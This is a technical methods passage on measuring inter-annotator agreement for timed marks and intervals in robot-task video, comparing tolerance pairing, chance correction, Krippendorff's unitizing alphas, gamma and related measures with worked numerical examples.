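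Kappa computed from a list of events can be low even when observers mostly agree. In *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems* (2025), three observers recorded when calves suckled, and the researchers listed 140 events and noted who had recorded each one. Agreement was poor for very short events. After the researchers dropped events under 16 seconds, all three observers agreed on 85 per cent of the remaining 74, yet kappa was only 0.21. The researchers attribute the low kappa to prevalence, meaning that "recorded" was far more common than "not recorded".

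If the list contained only events that at least one observer had recorded, it excluded cases where both observers agreed that nothing happened. The same would be true for A and B. Of their seven apparent events, both marked six and only A marked the other, so they agree on 86 per cent. Chance agreement is also 86 per cent, because A marked all seven and B marked six, so kappa is 0.

### Pairing marks within a tolerance

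A better approach is to pair the marks before scoring them. The researcher chooses a tolerance, the largest time difference at which two marks still count as the same event, and pairs each of A's marks with at most one of B's. If A made $n_A$ marks, B made $n_B$, and m pairs fall within the tolerance, the share paired is

$$S = \frac{2m}{n_A + n_B}$$

At a tolerance of 1 second, the only pairs are 210 with 211 and 288 with 287, so S is 4/13, or 0.31. At 3 seconds there are five pairs and S is 0.77. At 6 seconds there are six pairs and S is 0.92, the highest value possible here, since B made only six marks. The long blank stretches don't affect the score, and an annotator who marks nothing gets zero.

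The pairing should ignore signs. If it only matched marks with the same sign, A's positive mark at 210 and B's negative mark at 211 would both remain unpaired. A project manager would see two missed events and might tell both annotators to watch more closely, even though both saw the event and disagreed about what it meant.

Sign agreement can then be scored separately on the paired marks. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (2026) uses a similar two-stage method for clinical notes. Two raters first decided whether each of 160 notes recorded self-harm, and the researchers computed a kappa for that decision. They then computed a second kappa for whether the self-harm was recent, using only the notes where both raters had found it.

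### How many pairs chance would produce

A wide enough tolerance will pair unrelated marks. To estimate how often this happens, we can hold A's record fixed and slide B's marks along the episode by every whole number of seconds from 0 to 299, with marks that pass the end re-entering at the start. This preserves the number and spacing of B's marks but breaks almost all their connection to events in the video. The chance level is the average share of marks paired over all 300 positions.

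Here it can be worked out by hand. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ways to choose one mark from each annotator. For any such pair, 7 of the 300 positions bring the two marks within 3 seconds of each other. The average is therefore 42 × 7/300 = 0.98 pairs, or a share of 0.15. The same formula as for kappa gives the corrected score, with the share paired in place of raw agreement:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S - S_{\text{chance}}}{1 - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

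| Tolerance | Pairs | Share paired | Chance level | Corrected share | Pairs with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 s | 4 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 s | 5 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 4 of 5 |
| 6 s | 6 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 5 of 6 |
| 10 s | 6 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 5 of 6 |

Widening the tolerance can lower the chance-corrected share of paired marks, even though it can never lower the uncorrected share. Going from 6 to 10 seconds adds no new pairs but makes accidental ones more likely.

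The share of marks that two annotators would pair by chance rises with the number of marks. At the Playhouse average of 14 marks per five-minute episode, two annotators clicking at random would pair about a quarter of their marks at a 3-second tolerance. An observed share of 0.5 would then be only about twice the chance level.

Researchers have used similar baselines for annotated video. For *ASL STEM Wiki* (2024), a collection of science articles interpreted into American Sign Language, five professional interpreters marked the stretches of fingerspelling in the same 15 sentences. Their average overlap was 0.7, compared with 0.15 when the researchers randomly shuffled the marked stretches within each sentence.

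Sliding the marks assumes that they could fall anywhere in the episode. But if every episode begins with an instruction and ends with a successful placement, annotators will tend to mark similar times even when they pay little attention. A stricter baseline compares A's record of one episode with B's record of another, which preserves this tendency but requires many episodes of similar length.

Sign agreement also needs a chance correction. At 6 seconds, A and B agree on the sign of five pairs out of six, or 83 per cent. But all six of A's paired marks are positive, so chance agreement is also 83 per cent and kappa is 0. One episode is too short to judge by, but each annotator recorded one regression that the other did not. A project that pools hundreds of episodes should report agreement on negative marks separately, because the far more numerous positive marks would otherwise hide it.

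### Greedy and optimal pairing

When marks are far apart, as they are for A and B, any sensible method finds the same pairs. Pairing gets harder when events come in quick succession. Suppose a robot drops blocks into a box, A marks progress at 100 and 104 seconds, B marks it at 103 and 107, and the tolerance is 3 seconds.

Greedy pairing matches the two closest marks first, A's 104 and B's 103. That leaves 100 and 107, which are too far apart to match, so there is one pair and a share of 0.5. Optimal pairing makes as many pairs as possible and breaks ties by choosing the smallest total time difference. It pairs 100 with 103 and 104 with 107, for a share of 1.

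Optimal pairing isn't always more accurate than greedy pairing. If B always clicks about three seconds late, both annotators saw the same two blocks and the optimal answer is right, but if A missed the last block and B missed the first, the greedy answer is right. B's timing elsewhere in the episode can help to show which happened. With optimal pairing, a poor early match can't disrupt later ones, and the method is simple to compute when only the number of pairs matters. The algorithm goes through both records in time order and compares the earliest unused mark from each. If the two marks are within the tolerance, it pairs them; otherwise, it sets the earlier one aside as unpaired and continues. A project should use the same method for observed agreement and for the chance level, because optimal pairing also finds more accidental pairs.

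Pairing every mark with its nearest neighbour, without removing marks already used, is worse than either method. If A marks one pick-up at 50 seconds and B marks it twice, at 49 and 51, both of B's marks are paired with A's and the score does not penalise the duplicate.

### Choosing a tolerance

Published tolerances vary with the behaviour and the equipment. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, a study of how macaques respond to people's actions, a second observer coded a fifth of the trials frame by frame. Even with a tolerance of 120 milliseconds, or three video frames, kappas ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. *Support System for the Assessment and Intervention During the Manual Material Handling*, a study of training for lifting and carrying at work, computed agreement at tolerances from 0.5 to 2 seconds. For progress marks, the tolerance should depend on how close together the events are and how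 much annotators' times differ.

If the guidelines treat two events as separate, the tolerance should be less than half the time between them, so that no mark falls within the tolerance of both. In the rubber duck video, the robot drops the duck at 15.0 seconds and lifts it again at 20.1. Half that gap is 2.55 seconds, so a tolerance of 3 seconds would be slightly too wide for this task.

To collect the time differences, two annotators mark the same few dozen episodes in a pilot, and the researcher lists the differences between nearby marks using a wide window, such as 10 seconds. Differences between marks of the same event cluster around a typical value, while differences between unrelated marks spread evenly across the window. The tolerance should extend to where the cluster thins out into the even spread. For A and B, five of the six differences are 3 seconds or less, and the other is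 6. Before widening the tolerance to include it, someone should check the video between 95 and 101 seconds to see whether the two marks refer to the same event. Choosing 6 seconds because it gives the best score would make the measurement circular, so the project should set the tolerance using the pilot and then apply it to new episodes.

B clicks later than A in five pairs out of six, and the median difference is 2 seconds. Moving all of B's marks 2 seconds earlier doubles the share paired at a 1-second tolerance, from 0.31 to 0.62. Much of the disagreement at that tolerance is therefore a steady lag, which retraining or a simple correction could remove. The two records alone can't show whether B is late or A is early.

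For these reasons, reporting the share of marks paired at every tolerance from one frame up to several seconds is better than reporting a single number. A curve that starts low and climbs steeply, as it does here, indicates that annotators see the same events but time them differently. If the curve instead levels off at 0.6, they are marking different events, and choosing frames more carefully would not fix that. Readers who need tighter timing than the original project can also find the value at their own tolerance.

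### Five algorithms compared by simulation

Psychologists and animal researchers faced the same problem long before anyone trained a reward model, and built software for it. Bakeman, Quera and Gnisci compared five algorithms in a short 2008 paper, then in full in *Observer agreement for timed-event sequential data* (2009).

| Algorithm | How it compares two records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
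| Time-unit kappa | checks each second separately | small timing differences count as full disagreements |
| Time-unit kappa with tolerance | accepts a match within a few seconds, often two | can overlook extra marks |
| The Observer | links events by a series of rules | can link distant events, or one event to several |
| INTERACT | modifies those rules and counts leftover events as omissions | can still link one event to several |
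| GSEQ | aligns the two sequences at the lowest total cost | the user has to set the costs |

GSEQ uses a form of optimal pairing adapted from a method that biologists use to align DNA sequences. The user assigns a penalty to each kind of mismatch, including an event that only one observer recorded. Dynamic programming then finds the whole-sequence alignment with the lowest total penalty without trying every possibility.

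To test the algorithms, Bakeman and colleagues generated artificial records and simulated observers who coded them with 75, 85 or 95 per cent accuracy. They varied the number of codes (5, 10 or 15) and how much the codes differed in frequency and duration, and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. Time-unit kappa with tolerance tended to give the highest values and GSEQ the lowest, with The Observer and INTERACT in between. A 2-second tolerance raised time-unit kappa by 0.06 on average.

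They prefer GSEQ among the event-based algorithms because they think the other two algorithms' linking rules overestimate agreement. The simulation is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, since a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Their argument about how each algorithm links events is more convincing. The Observer has also changed since they tested it. According to *The Observer XT 17 reliability analysis*, from its maker Noldus, the software now counts events with no counterpart, and events outside the time window, as disagreements.

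Bakeman and colleagues recommend reporting both a time-unit kappa and an event-based one, reasoning that the true value probably lies between them. Counting time units overstates how many decisions an observer makes, while counting events omits the decisions that nothing has changed. This advice suits behaviour that lasts, such as where a patient is looking, better than progress marks, which have no duration. For A and B, a 2-second tolerance raises time-unit kappa from −0.02 to about 0.76, a much larger increase than the 0.06 in the simulation.

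That 0.76 is also too high. The algorithm takes each second of A's record and looks for a match within 2 seconds in B's. Every second that A left blank has a blank second near it in B's record, so B's extra marks don't lower the score. Starting from B's record misses A's extra marks in the same way, and averaging the two results doesn't correct the error. One-to-one pairing at the same tolerance gives a corrected share of 0.57.

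### Three algorithms tested against criterion records

A simulation can show that two algorithms disagree, but real observers make less tidy mistakes. Mudford, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Observer Accuracy in Continuous Recording of Rate and Duration*, had 12 observers record behaviour from video on handheld computers, then compared their records with criterion records. They tested the three algorithms that behaviour analysts use most often:

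- Exact agreement divides the session into short intervals, usually 10 seconds, and gives the percentage in which both records contain the same number of responses.
- Block-by-block agreement uses the same intervals but gives partial credit, dividing the smaller count by the larger.
- Time-window analysis pairs individual responses within a tolerance and divides the number of pairs by the number of pairs plus unpaired responses.

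Exact and block-by-block agreement gave inflated scores when responses were infrequent. At 23.5 responses per minute, exact agreement was too strict, because a single extra response makes a whole interval count as a disagreement. Time-window analysis seemed to inflate accuracy at relatively high rates but not at 4.8 responses per minute, the low rate in the study. At 23.5 per minute, a response occurs every 2.6 seconds, so the responses in almost any record would have matches within a window of a couple of seconds.

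Progress marks occur less often than even the low rate. Annotator A made 1.4 per minute, and the Playhouse average was 2.8. At those rates, the two interval methods are likely to overstate agreement between annotators, and pairing marks within a tolerance is the safest of the three methods.

In the example, intervals with no marks inflate the agreement. A and B have the same number of marks in 27 of the 30 ten-second intervals, which gives 90 per cent agreement by either interval method, but in 22 of those 27 neither annotator marked anything. An annotator who marked nothing at all would get 77 per cent. Time-window analysis at 3 seconds gives A and B 63 per cent, and gives the annotator with no marks zero.

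Both interval methods are still in use. *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) states that an interval with nothing in either record counts as 100 per cent agreement. *Cortisol as a Biomarker for Stress During the Assessment and Treatment* (2025) uses exact agreement for counts and reports 99.6 per cent for one participant's disruptive behaviour. The observers may well have been excellent, but the figure would be easier to judge if the number of responses were given with it.

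Fixed intervals also separate marks on either side of an edge, however close they are. A's mark at 95 and B's at 101 land in different intervals, and so would marks at 99.9 and 100.1. In *Accuracy of paper-and-pencil systematic observation versus computer-aided systems*, two observers with more than ten years' experience prepared the criterion records. Most of their disagreements involved events near the edge of a 10-second interval, events in quick succession, or events that were hard to see or hear. Pairing marks within a tolerance removes only the edge problem.

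### EasyDIAg and STEADY

Holle and Rein designed EasyDIAg, a free program, for annotations that have a start and an end. It measures the overlap between two annotations as a share of the longer one. It then pairs annotations greedily, linking the two with the greatest overlap, removing both from the list and repeating until no remaining pair overlaps by more than a set threshold, 60 per cent by default. It uses the labels only after all the links are made.

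The result is a table with a row for each label one rater used and a column for each label the other used. Matching labels fall on the diagonal and conflicting labels fall elsewhere. An extra row and column, called "nil", hold the annotations that only one rater made. The cell where the nil row and nil column cross is always empty, because nobody records events that both raters missed. EasyDIAg treats that cell as impossible, rather than as a count of zero, when it calculates kappa, which avoids the difficulty with kappa on event lists.

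In a test of EasyDIAg, two raters made 1,964 annotations in 53 minutes of video of people retelling Mr. Bean clips. EasyDIAg linked 79 per cent of the annotations. The table counts each link twice, once for each rater, so this is the same quantity as the share paired for A and B. About 88 per cent of the linked annotations had the same label. Multiplying the two percentages gives 69 per cent overall, but that figure alone wouldn't show that the raters had more trouble finding movements than naming them.

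Raising the overlap threshold lowered kappa, most sharply above 80 per cent and especially for the briefest movements. Holle and Rein therefore ask users to report the threshold with every result. Progress marks need a tolerance curve for much the same reason.

They also ran GSEQ on the same data. The overall kappas were nearly identical, at 0.61 for EasyDIAg and 0.59 for GSEQ, but the two methods classified the disagreements differently. EasyDIAg found 95 linked pairs with conflicting labels, while GSEQ found only nine label conflicts and counted most of the others as events that one rater had missed. A project that relied on GSEQ might train its annotators to watch more carefully when they needed clearer label definitions. But EasyDIAg does badly when one rater marks a long movement and the other divides it into several short ones. GSEQ handles these cases better.

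A progress mark has no duration, so EasyDIAg can't measure its overlap directly. One workaround is to turn each mark into an interval of fixed length centred on the click. With the default threshold, intervals of 7.5 seconds will link if their centres are less than 3 seconds apart. It is simpler to pair the marks by time and keep the table with its nil row and column. At a 3-second tolerance, the table for A and B is:

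| | B positive | B negative | B nil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A nil | 1 | 0 | impossible |

*STEADY* (Esselink, Oomen and Roelofsen, 2025) extends EasyDIAg because EasyDIAg focused mainly on whether annotators chose the same label, and less on whether they had identified the same events. STEADY distinguishes kinds of pairing failure and calculates the share of annotations paired for each annotator and each label. It can also account for annotators' confidence.

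With a 3-second tolerance, 5 of A's 7 marks (0.71) and 5 of B's 6 marks (0.83) are paired. It also helps to split the unpaired marks by type. A's mark at 95 seconds is 6 seconds from one of B's marks, so the mismatch may be a timing problem, while A's mark at 140 seconds has none of B's marks within 20 seconds. Knowing how confident A was would help to interpret the mark at 140. If A was sure, B probably missed a regression; if A was guessing, the guidelines may need another example. Annotators could record their confidence with one extra key press, though this would slow them down a little.

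### What to report

A project that has two annotators for some of its episodes could report the following, shown here with the results for A and B:

- The unpaired marks of each annotator, by sign. At 3 seconds, A has one positive and one negative mark unpaired, and B has one positive.
- The time differences, with their direction. B's marks come a median of 2 seconds after A's, and range from 1 second earlier to 6 seconds later.
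- Sign agreement on the paired marks, with negative marks shown separately. At 6 seconds, five of six pairs have the same sign, and A and B agree on no regression.
- The share paired and the chance level at each tolerance, with the pairing method and the number of episodes. Resampling whole episodes at random, with replacement, gives a margin of error, whereas resampling single marks would ignore the fact that marks in one episode tend to go right or wrong together.

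## Measuring agreement on intervals and boundaries

In many robot protocols, annotators mark intervals instead of single moments, such as the stretch of video in which a robot loses a screw and goes back for another. They must decide how many intervals there are, where each one begins and ends, and how to label it, which content analysts call unitizing. One annotator may record a long fumble as a single regression, while another records two short ones with a pause between them. A measure of agreement on intervals therefore has to account for differences in number, length, timing and label.

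### Temporal overlap

The simplest score for a pair of intervals is their overlap (shared time divided by total time covered), which Moltisanti and colleagues used for everyday actions. It is also known as intersection over union (IoU). If two intervals have the same length ℓ and one starts d seconds after the other, with d smaller than ℓ, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\ell - d}{\ell + d}$$

The same timing error therefore costs a short event much more than a long one:

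| Length of event | Overlap after a 1-second shift | Shift that lowers the overlap to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.33 | 0.7 s |
| 5 s | 0.67 | 1.7 s |
| 20 s | 0.90 | 6.7 s |
| 60 s | 0.97 | 20 s |

The same timing difference lowers overlap more for short intervals, which matters for regressions because an object can slip and fall within a second or two. If a project requires an overlap of at least 0.5, its annotators have to agree on a two-second slip to within 0.7 seconds, but can be 20 seconds apart on a minute of steady folding. Average overlap will also tend to be lower for regressions than for progress, even if annotators time both equally well. Reporting the differences in start and end times in seconds, alongside the overlap, helps readers tell whether a low overlap comes from poor timing or short intervals.

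Overlap is calculated for one pair of intervals at a time, so the annotators' intervals must first be matched. Averaging overlap across the matched pairs leaves out any event that only one annotator recorded.

The example below is small enough to work through by hand. In a 100-second episode, a robot loads two mugs into a dishwasher, and the first mug slips out of the rack before the robot starts on the second. Three annotators record it:

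| Annotator | First mug (progress) | Slip (regression) | Second mug (progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5–25 s | 40–44 s | 50–80 s |
| E | 7–27 s | 42–46 s | 52–82 s |
| F | 5–25 s | none | 50–80 s |

E marked every event that D marked, but put each start and end two seconds later. F matched D's times exactly but missed the slip. E's overlaps with D are 0.82, 0.33 and 0.88, an average of 0.68. F's average is 1.00 if the missed slip is left out, or 0.67 if it counts as zero.

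### Krippendorff's alphas for unitizing

Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, sets out four coefficients for data like these. All of them have the form

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

which puts them on the same scale as kappa. They differ in what they compare and in how they treat gaps, the stretches where an annotator recorded no interval:

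| Coefficient | What it compares | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| $_U\alpha$ | each interval with the intervals it overlaps, by position and label | ignored where both annotators have one |
| $_u\alpha$ | the two annotators' labels at every moment | count as one more label |
| $_{\mid u}\alpha$ | whether each moment is inside an interval at all | one of only two labels |
| $_{cu}\alpha$ | the labels at moments when both annotators have an interval | left out |

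The second coefficient, $_u\alpha$, is the easiest to calculate. With two annotators, the observed disagreement is the share of the episode in which their labels differ. D and E differ for two seconds at each end of each interval, 12 seconds in all, so their observed disagreement is 0.12. D and F differ only during the slip, so their observed disagreement is 0.04.

For the expected disagreement, Krippendorff pools the two records and pairs their contents at random. Write L for the pooled length, here 200 seconds, and $L_c$ for the pooled length of each label, counting gaps as a label. The expected disagreement is then

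$$\frac{L^2 - \sum_c L_c^2}{L^2 - Q}$$

The numerator counts the pairings with different labels. Q is the sum of the squared lengths of the intervals plus the total length of the gaps. Subtracting Q prevents the formula from pairing an interval with itself. D and E together have 100 seconds of progress, 8 of regression and 92 of gaps, and Q is 2,724. The expected disagreement is therefore 21,472/37,276, or 0.576, and $_u\alpha$ is 1 − 0.12/0.576 = 0.79. For D and F, the expected disagreement is 0.557 and $_u\alpha$ is 0.93.

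By this coefficient, F agrees with D more closely than E does, even though F missed the only regression in the episode. This happens because the coefficient is calculated second by second, and the regression lasted only four seconds.

$_U\alpha$ compares whole intervals. For each overlapping pair, it adds up the time covered by only one interval and, if the labels differ, the time covered by both. An interval that lies entirely within the other annotator's gap adds twice its length to the disagreement. Disagreement averages 4 for D and E and 2.67 for D and F, compared with about 26 expected by chance in both cases. The resulting coefficients are 0.85 and 0.90, so F still agrees with D more than E does, though by a smaller margin.

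$_{\mid u}\alpha$ does not distinguish progress from regression, and is 0.77 for E and 0.93 for F. $_{cu}\alpha$ depends only on labels. It is 1 for E, because D and E never give conflicting labels to the same moment. It is undefined for F, because all the moments that both D and F put inside an interval are labeled progress, so the disagreement expected by chance is zero.

These coefficients can differ a good deal on the same data. In Krippendorff's example, with two observers and nine intervals, $_U\alpha$ is 0.49, $_u\alpha$ and $_{\mid u}\alpha$ are both 0.34, and $_{cu}\alpha$, which draws on only 39 per cent of the recording, is 0.46. A paper that reports "Krippendorff's alpha" for intervals should therefore specify which coefficient it uses.

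A reported agreement score should also have a margin of error. *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016) documents free software that takes a list of start and end times and estimates this margin by resampling. For the $_u\alpha$ of 0.34, the 95 per cent interval is 0.25 to 0.53.

### Gamma

*The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure* (Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, 2015) proposed a coefficient that counts events instead of seconds. It was developed for texts, where a short phrase can matter as much as a long passage, but it works on any recording with a time axis.

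The calculation starts with a cost for pairing an interval u from one annotator with an interval v from another. The cost for position compares the starts (s) and ends (e), and divides by the combined length:

$$d_{pos}(u,v) = \left(\frac{|s_u - s_v| + |e_u - e_v|}{(e_u - s_u) + (e_v - s_v)}\right)^2$$

Conflicting labels add a penalty of 1, as does an unmatched interval. The penalty can be smaller for related labels, which would suit a protocol that distinguishes "suboptimal" from "regressed".

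An optimisation program then searches for the pairing with the lowest total penalty over the whole episode. This is a form of the optimal pairing described earlier for marks, but without a fixed tolerance. Leaving two intervals unpaired adds a penalty of 2, so the program pairs them only when the penalty for pairing them is lower. For example, two one-second slips that begin 1.2 seconds apart don't overlap, so the alphas would treat them as unrelated events. Gamma can still pair them, with a penalty of 1.44.

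Dividing the lowest total by the average number of intervals per annotator gives the observed disorder, and

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disorder}}{\text{expected disorder}}$$

For D and E, the three pairs contribute 0.01, 0.25 and 0.004, so the observed disorder is 0.264/3 = 0.09. For D and F, the two pairs contribute 0 and the unpaired slip contributes 1. D and F have 2.5 intervals on average, so the observed disorder is 1/2.5 = 0.40.

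Mathet and colleagues estimate the expected disorder from random records, which they make by sliding real records around a loop, as in the chance correction for marks. When a project has many episodes, they recommend comparing records of different episodes instead. They start with 30 random sets and add more if the average disorder is still too imprecise.

A simplified version, which is enough here, slides the second record past D's in one-second steps and skips shifts of less than 18 seconds (the average length of D's intervals). The expected disorder is then 0.97 for E and 0.76 for F, so gamma is about 0.91 for E and 0.47 for F.

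| Measure of agreement with D | E (two seconds late) | F (missed the slip) |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of paired intervals | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| $_U\alpha$ | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| $_u\alpha$ | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| $_{\mid u}\alpha$ | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| $_{cu}\alpha$ | 1.00 | no value |
| Gamma (simplified) | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Gamma reverses the ranking. If F had recorded the slip but missed the 30 seconds of progress with the second mug, $_u\alpha$ would have fallen to 0.43, while the observed disorder would have stayed at 0.40, because gamma penalizes every missed event equally. Using one episode with three events exaggerates the contrast. A real project would pool many episodes, but pooling doesn't change what each coefficient counts.

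The right ranking depends on how the annotations are used. If each event becomes a step in the utility, as in the Playhouse study, F's record would lose the only downward step in the episode, and gamma is the better measure. If the intervals determine a progress curve second by second, E's 12 wrong seconds may distort the curve more than F's four. Even then, $_u\alpha$ alone is not enough for a project where dropped objects matter, because regressions can take up so little time that annotators could miss most of them without lowering the coefficient much.

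The two approaches also differ when one annotator splits an interval. Suppose one annotator records 20 seconds of regression as a single interval and the other records it as two adjoining halves. Their labels match at every moment, so the observed disagreement for $_u\alpha$ is zero. Gamma pairs the whole interval with one of the halves and counts the other half as missed. That penalty makes sense if the halves represent two separate drops. If they describe one long struggle, the penalty is unwanted, and it would be simpler to merge adjoining intervals with the same label before calculating agreement.

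Mathet and colleagues also tested gamma on simulated annotators who made one kind of error at a time, with severity ranging from no errors to random annotation. Gamma fell steadily from 1 to near 0 as the annotators misplaced or missed more intervals, whereas the alpha used for comparison sometimes rose as the errors got worse. However, the simulation favours gamma because it was designed for tasks where short units matter as much as long ones. The alpha was also a 2013 version that Krippendorff has since withdrawn, after a group that included Mathet and Widlöcher tested it and found a flaw. In that version, the penalty for a missed interval grew with the square of its length, so the penalty for missing ten seconds was a hundred times that for missing one. In the current $_u\alpha$, it is ten times as large.

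Several programs calculate gamma, and their settings can change the result. pygamma-agreement, a free Python library, implements the original method. *opt-gamma*, a variant for two annotators, bases its penalty for differences in position on temporal overlap and by default does not pair intervals whose overlap is below 0.5. D and E's records of the slip have an overlap of 0.33, so with that default *opt-gamma* would treat them as two separate events, each missed by one annotator.

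### Agreement on labels alone

A low gamma doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed about times, labels or the existence of events. Mathet's *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization* adds a coefficient for labels only. Gamma-cat keeps the pairs that gamma found and ignores unpaired intervals. It compares the labels within each pair, giving less weight to pairs whose positions match poorly, since the two intervals may not mark the same event. A variant, gamma-k, does this for one label at a time.

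Gamma-cat and $_{cu}\alpha$ are both meant to measure agreement on labels alone, but they weight the labels differently. Suppose F had noticed the slip at the right time but labelled it as progress. D and F would then have conflicting labels in 4 of the 54 seconds they both annotated, so the observed disagreement in $_{cu}\alpha$ would be 7 per cent. In gamma-cat, the observed disagreement would be one event out of three, or 33 per cent.

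In an example with three annotators, Mathet obtained 0.36 for gamma-cat and 0.08 for $_{cu}\alpha$. Much of the difference comes from two intervals with the same label. Because they are short, they account for only 10 per cent of the weight in $_{cu}\alpha$, compared with 39 per cent in gamma-cat. For that label alone, gamma-k was 0.48, while the corresponding alpha was −0.15, which is worse than chance. A project manager would therefore think the label was moderately reliable or useless, depending on which coefficient they used.

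Timing errors can also affect $_{cu}\alpha$. In a protocol without gaps, such as one that divides the whole video into rising and falling progress, every late boundary makes one annotator's "rising" overlap with the other's "falling". $_{cu}\alpha$ counts those seconds as confusion about the labels, even if both annotators recorded the same sequence of rises and falls. When the annotators in Mathet's simulations got every label right but misplaced the intervals, gamma-cat stayed at 1 until the shifts were more than half of the maximum. $_{cu}\alpha$ began to fall almost at once and was down to 0.5 at 80 per cent of the maximum shift.

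For progress annotation, gamma-k for the regression label is probably the most useful of these label scores, because a pooled score mostly reflects the more common label. It leaves out every regression that only one annotator marked, so reports should also include a count of unpaired regressions.

### Marks with no length

None of these measures is defined for single marks such as clicks, which cover no time. The overlap of two clicks is zero divided by zero. For $_u\alpha$, both records would consist entirely of gaps, so the observed and expected disagreement would both be zero. Gamma divides by the combined length of two intervals, which would also be zero.

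To use them anyway, a researcher has to give every mark an assumed width w. The cost of pairing two marks d seconds apart in gamma is then

$$d_{pos} = \left(\frac{d}{w}\right)^2$$

with 1 added if their signs conflict. Gamma will pair two marks of the same sign up to about 1.4w apart, and two marks of opposite sign up to w apart. The width is a tolerance in disguise.

Changing the width can change gamma considerably. For annotators A and B from the previous section, with chance estimated by sliding B's marks as before, gamma is about 0.48 with a width of 3 seconds and about 0.66 with a width of 6 seconds. The larger width allows the marks at 95 and 101 seconds to be paired and reduces the penalty for every other delay.

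A project that reports gamma for marks has to report the width it assumed for them, and should show the result at several widths. Pairing marks within a stated tolerance is usually better, because it gives the share of marks paired, the delays and the sign agreement separately, whereas gamma combines them in one number. Assumed widths are more defensible when a protocol mixes marks and intervals and the project needs one measure for both.

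### Boundaries and time windows

Agreement is easier to measure when a protocol divides each episode into a fixed list of subtasks. Every annotator then places the same boundaries in the same order, so a project can match them by position and only needs the time difference at each one. Overlap would again be misleading, because the same timing error lowers it more for short subtasks than for long ones. In a 60-second T-shirt fold with the average subtask shares from *SARM*, grabbing the shirt and moving it to the centre take 3 seconds each. Placing the boundary between them one second late lowers their overlaps to 0.75 and 0.67. The same error between flattening and folding leaves overlaps of 0.94 and 0.97.

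Annotators who can choose how many boundaries to place may leave some out. Boundary edit distance is the smallest number of additions, deletions and near-miss corrections needed to turn one annotator's boundaries into the other's. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes it as often considered more robust than gamma for dividing up conversations, where boundaries are fuzzy. Its users must still choose a tolerance, which is how far apart two boundaries can be and still count as a near miss.

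Researchers who time hospital work have a similar problem, since they record which task a doctor or nurse is doing and when it changes. *Foundations for Studying Clinical Workflow* (Lopetegui, Yen and colleagues, 2020) recommends a set of scores instead of one, including the correlation between observers' task durations, the gaps between their time stamps for the same kind of task, and a comparison of task order by sequence alignment, the approach that GSEQ uses. A robot project could adopt the same three, using the time-stamp gaps to find annotators who consistently mark subtasks as starting late and the sequence alignment to find swapped steps.

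Another approach from hospital research divides the recording into short windows. *Inter-observer agreement and reliability assessment for observational studies of clinical work* (2019) matches two observers' windows by time and then applies iota, a coefficient that measures agreement across several kinds of label at once. On data from emergency physicians, iota was very similar to the average of separate Cohen's kappas under some conditions, but it worked better when data were sparse.

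Iota would suit a protocol that gives each moment of video a subtask, a quality rating and a cause of failure. It combines agreement on all three labels into one figure, so the project would still need a separate score for each label to explain a low result. Comparing labels window by window also has the same weaknesses as comparing them second by second, and it cannot distinguish one long interval from two adjoining ones.

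### Choosing a measure

The format of the annotations settles most of the choice:

| What annotators record | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Single marks | pairing within a tolerance |
| One label for each ready-made stretch of video | ordinary kappa |
| Boundaries from a fixed list of subtasks | time difference at each boundary |
| Boundaries, with their number left open | boundary edit distance |
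| Intervals that stand for separate events | gamma, with gamma-k for regressions |
| Intervals that set a value for every second | $_u\alpha$, with unpaired regressions counted separately |
| Several labels at every moment | iota on short windows |
| One verdict on the whole episode | ordinary kappa |

The fifth and sixth rows can describe the same annotations. Cao and colleagues' annotators mark regressed intervals, and a formula turns those into a curve, so the number of regressions and their total duration both matter. Reporting gamma and $_u\alpha$ together would suit that protocol. If $_u\alpha$ is high and gamma is low, annotators are probably missing short events. In the opposite case, as with E, they mark the same events but place the boundaries differently.

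An annotator might record both progress and regression for the same few seconds if a two-armed robot holds a jar steady with one arm and drops the lid with the other. This can rule out the alphas, because Mathet's alpha software rejects overlapping intervals from a single annotator, while gamma allows them.

### Agreement in two recent robot studies

*RoboGAZE* (2026) reports some of the most detailed agreement figures for intervals in robot video. Its benchmark of 914 clips, from 5 to 149 seconds long, tests AI systems that look for failures. The clips are AI-generated, so some failures, such as a gripper passing through a glass, couldn't happen to a real robot. Two annotators with robotics training independently labelled every clip, recording each failure's type, severity, and start and end times to a tenth of a second. A senior annotator then merged the two records.

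| Clips | Kappa for whether a clip contains a failure | Average overlap of matched failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 914 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Up to 15 s | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 15–40 s | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 40–80 s | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Over 80 s | 0.63 | 0.50 |

For a failure that lasts three seconds, an overlap of 0.61 corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 seconds, and an overlap of 0.50 to a shift of one second. Haste is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because annotators spent about 24 times a clip's running time on each pass. They had also completed four hours of training and a practice round of 30 clips.

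Both columns fall as clips get longer, possibly because annotators tire or lose track. But the figures don't isolate the effect of duration, because the type of robot and task also changes with clip length. Only 35 clips lasted more than 80 seconds, and only three of the benchmark's sources produce clips that long, two of which show two-armed robots.

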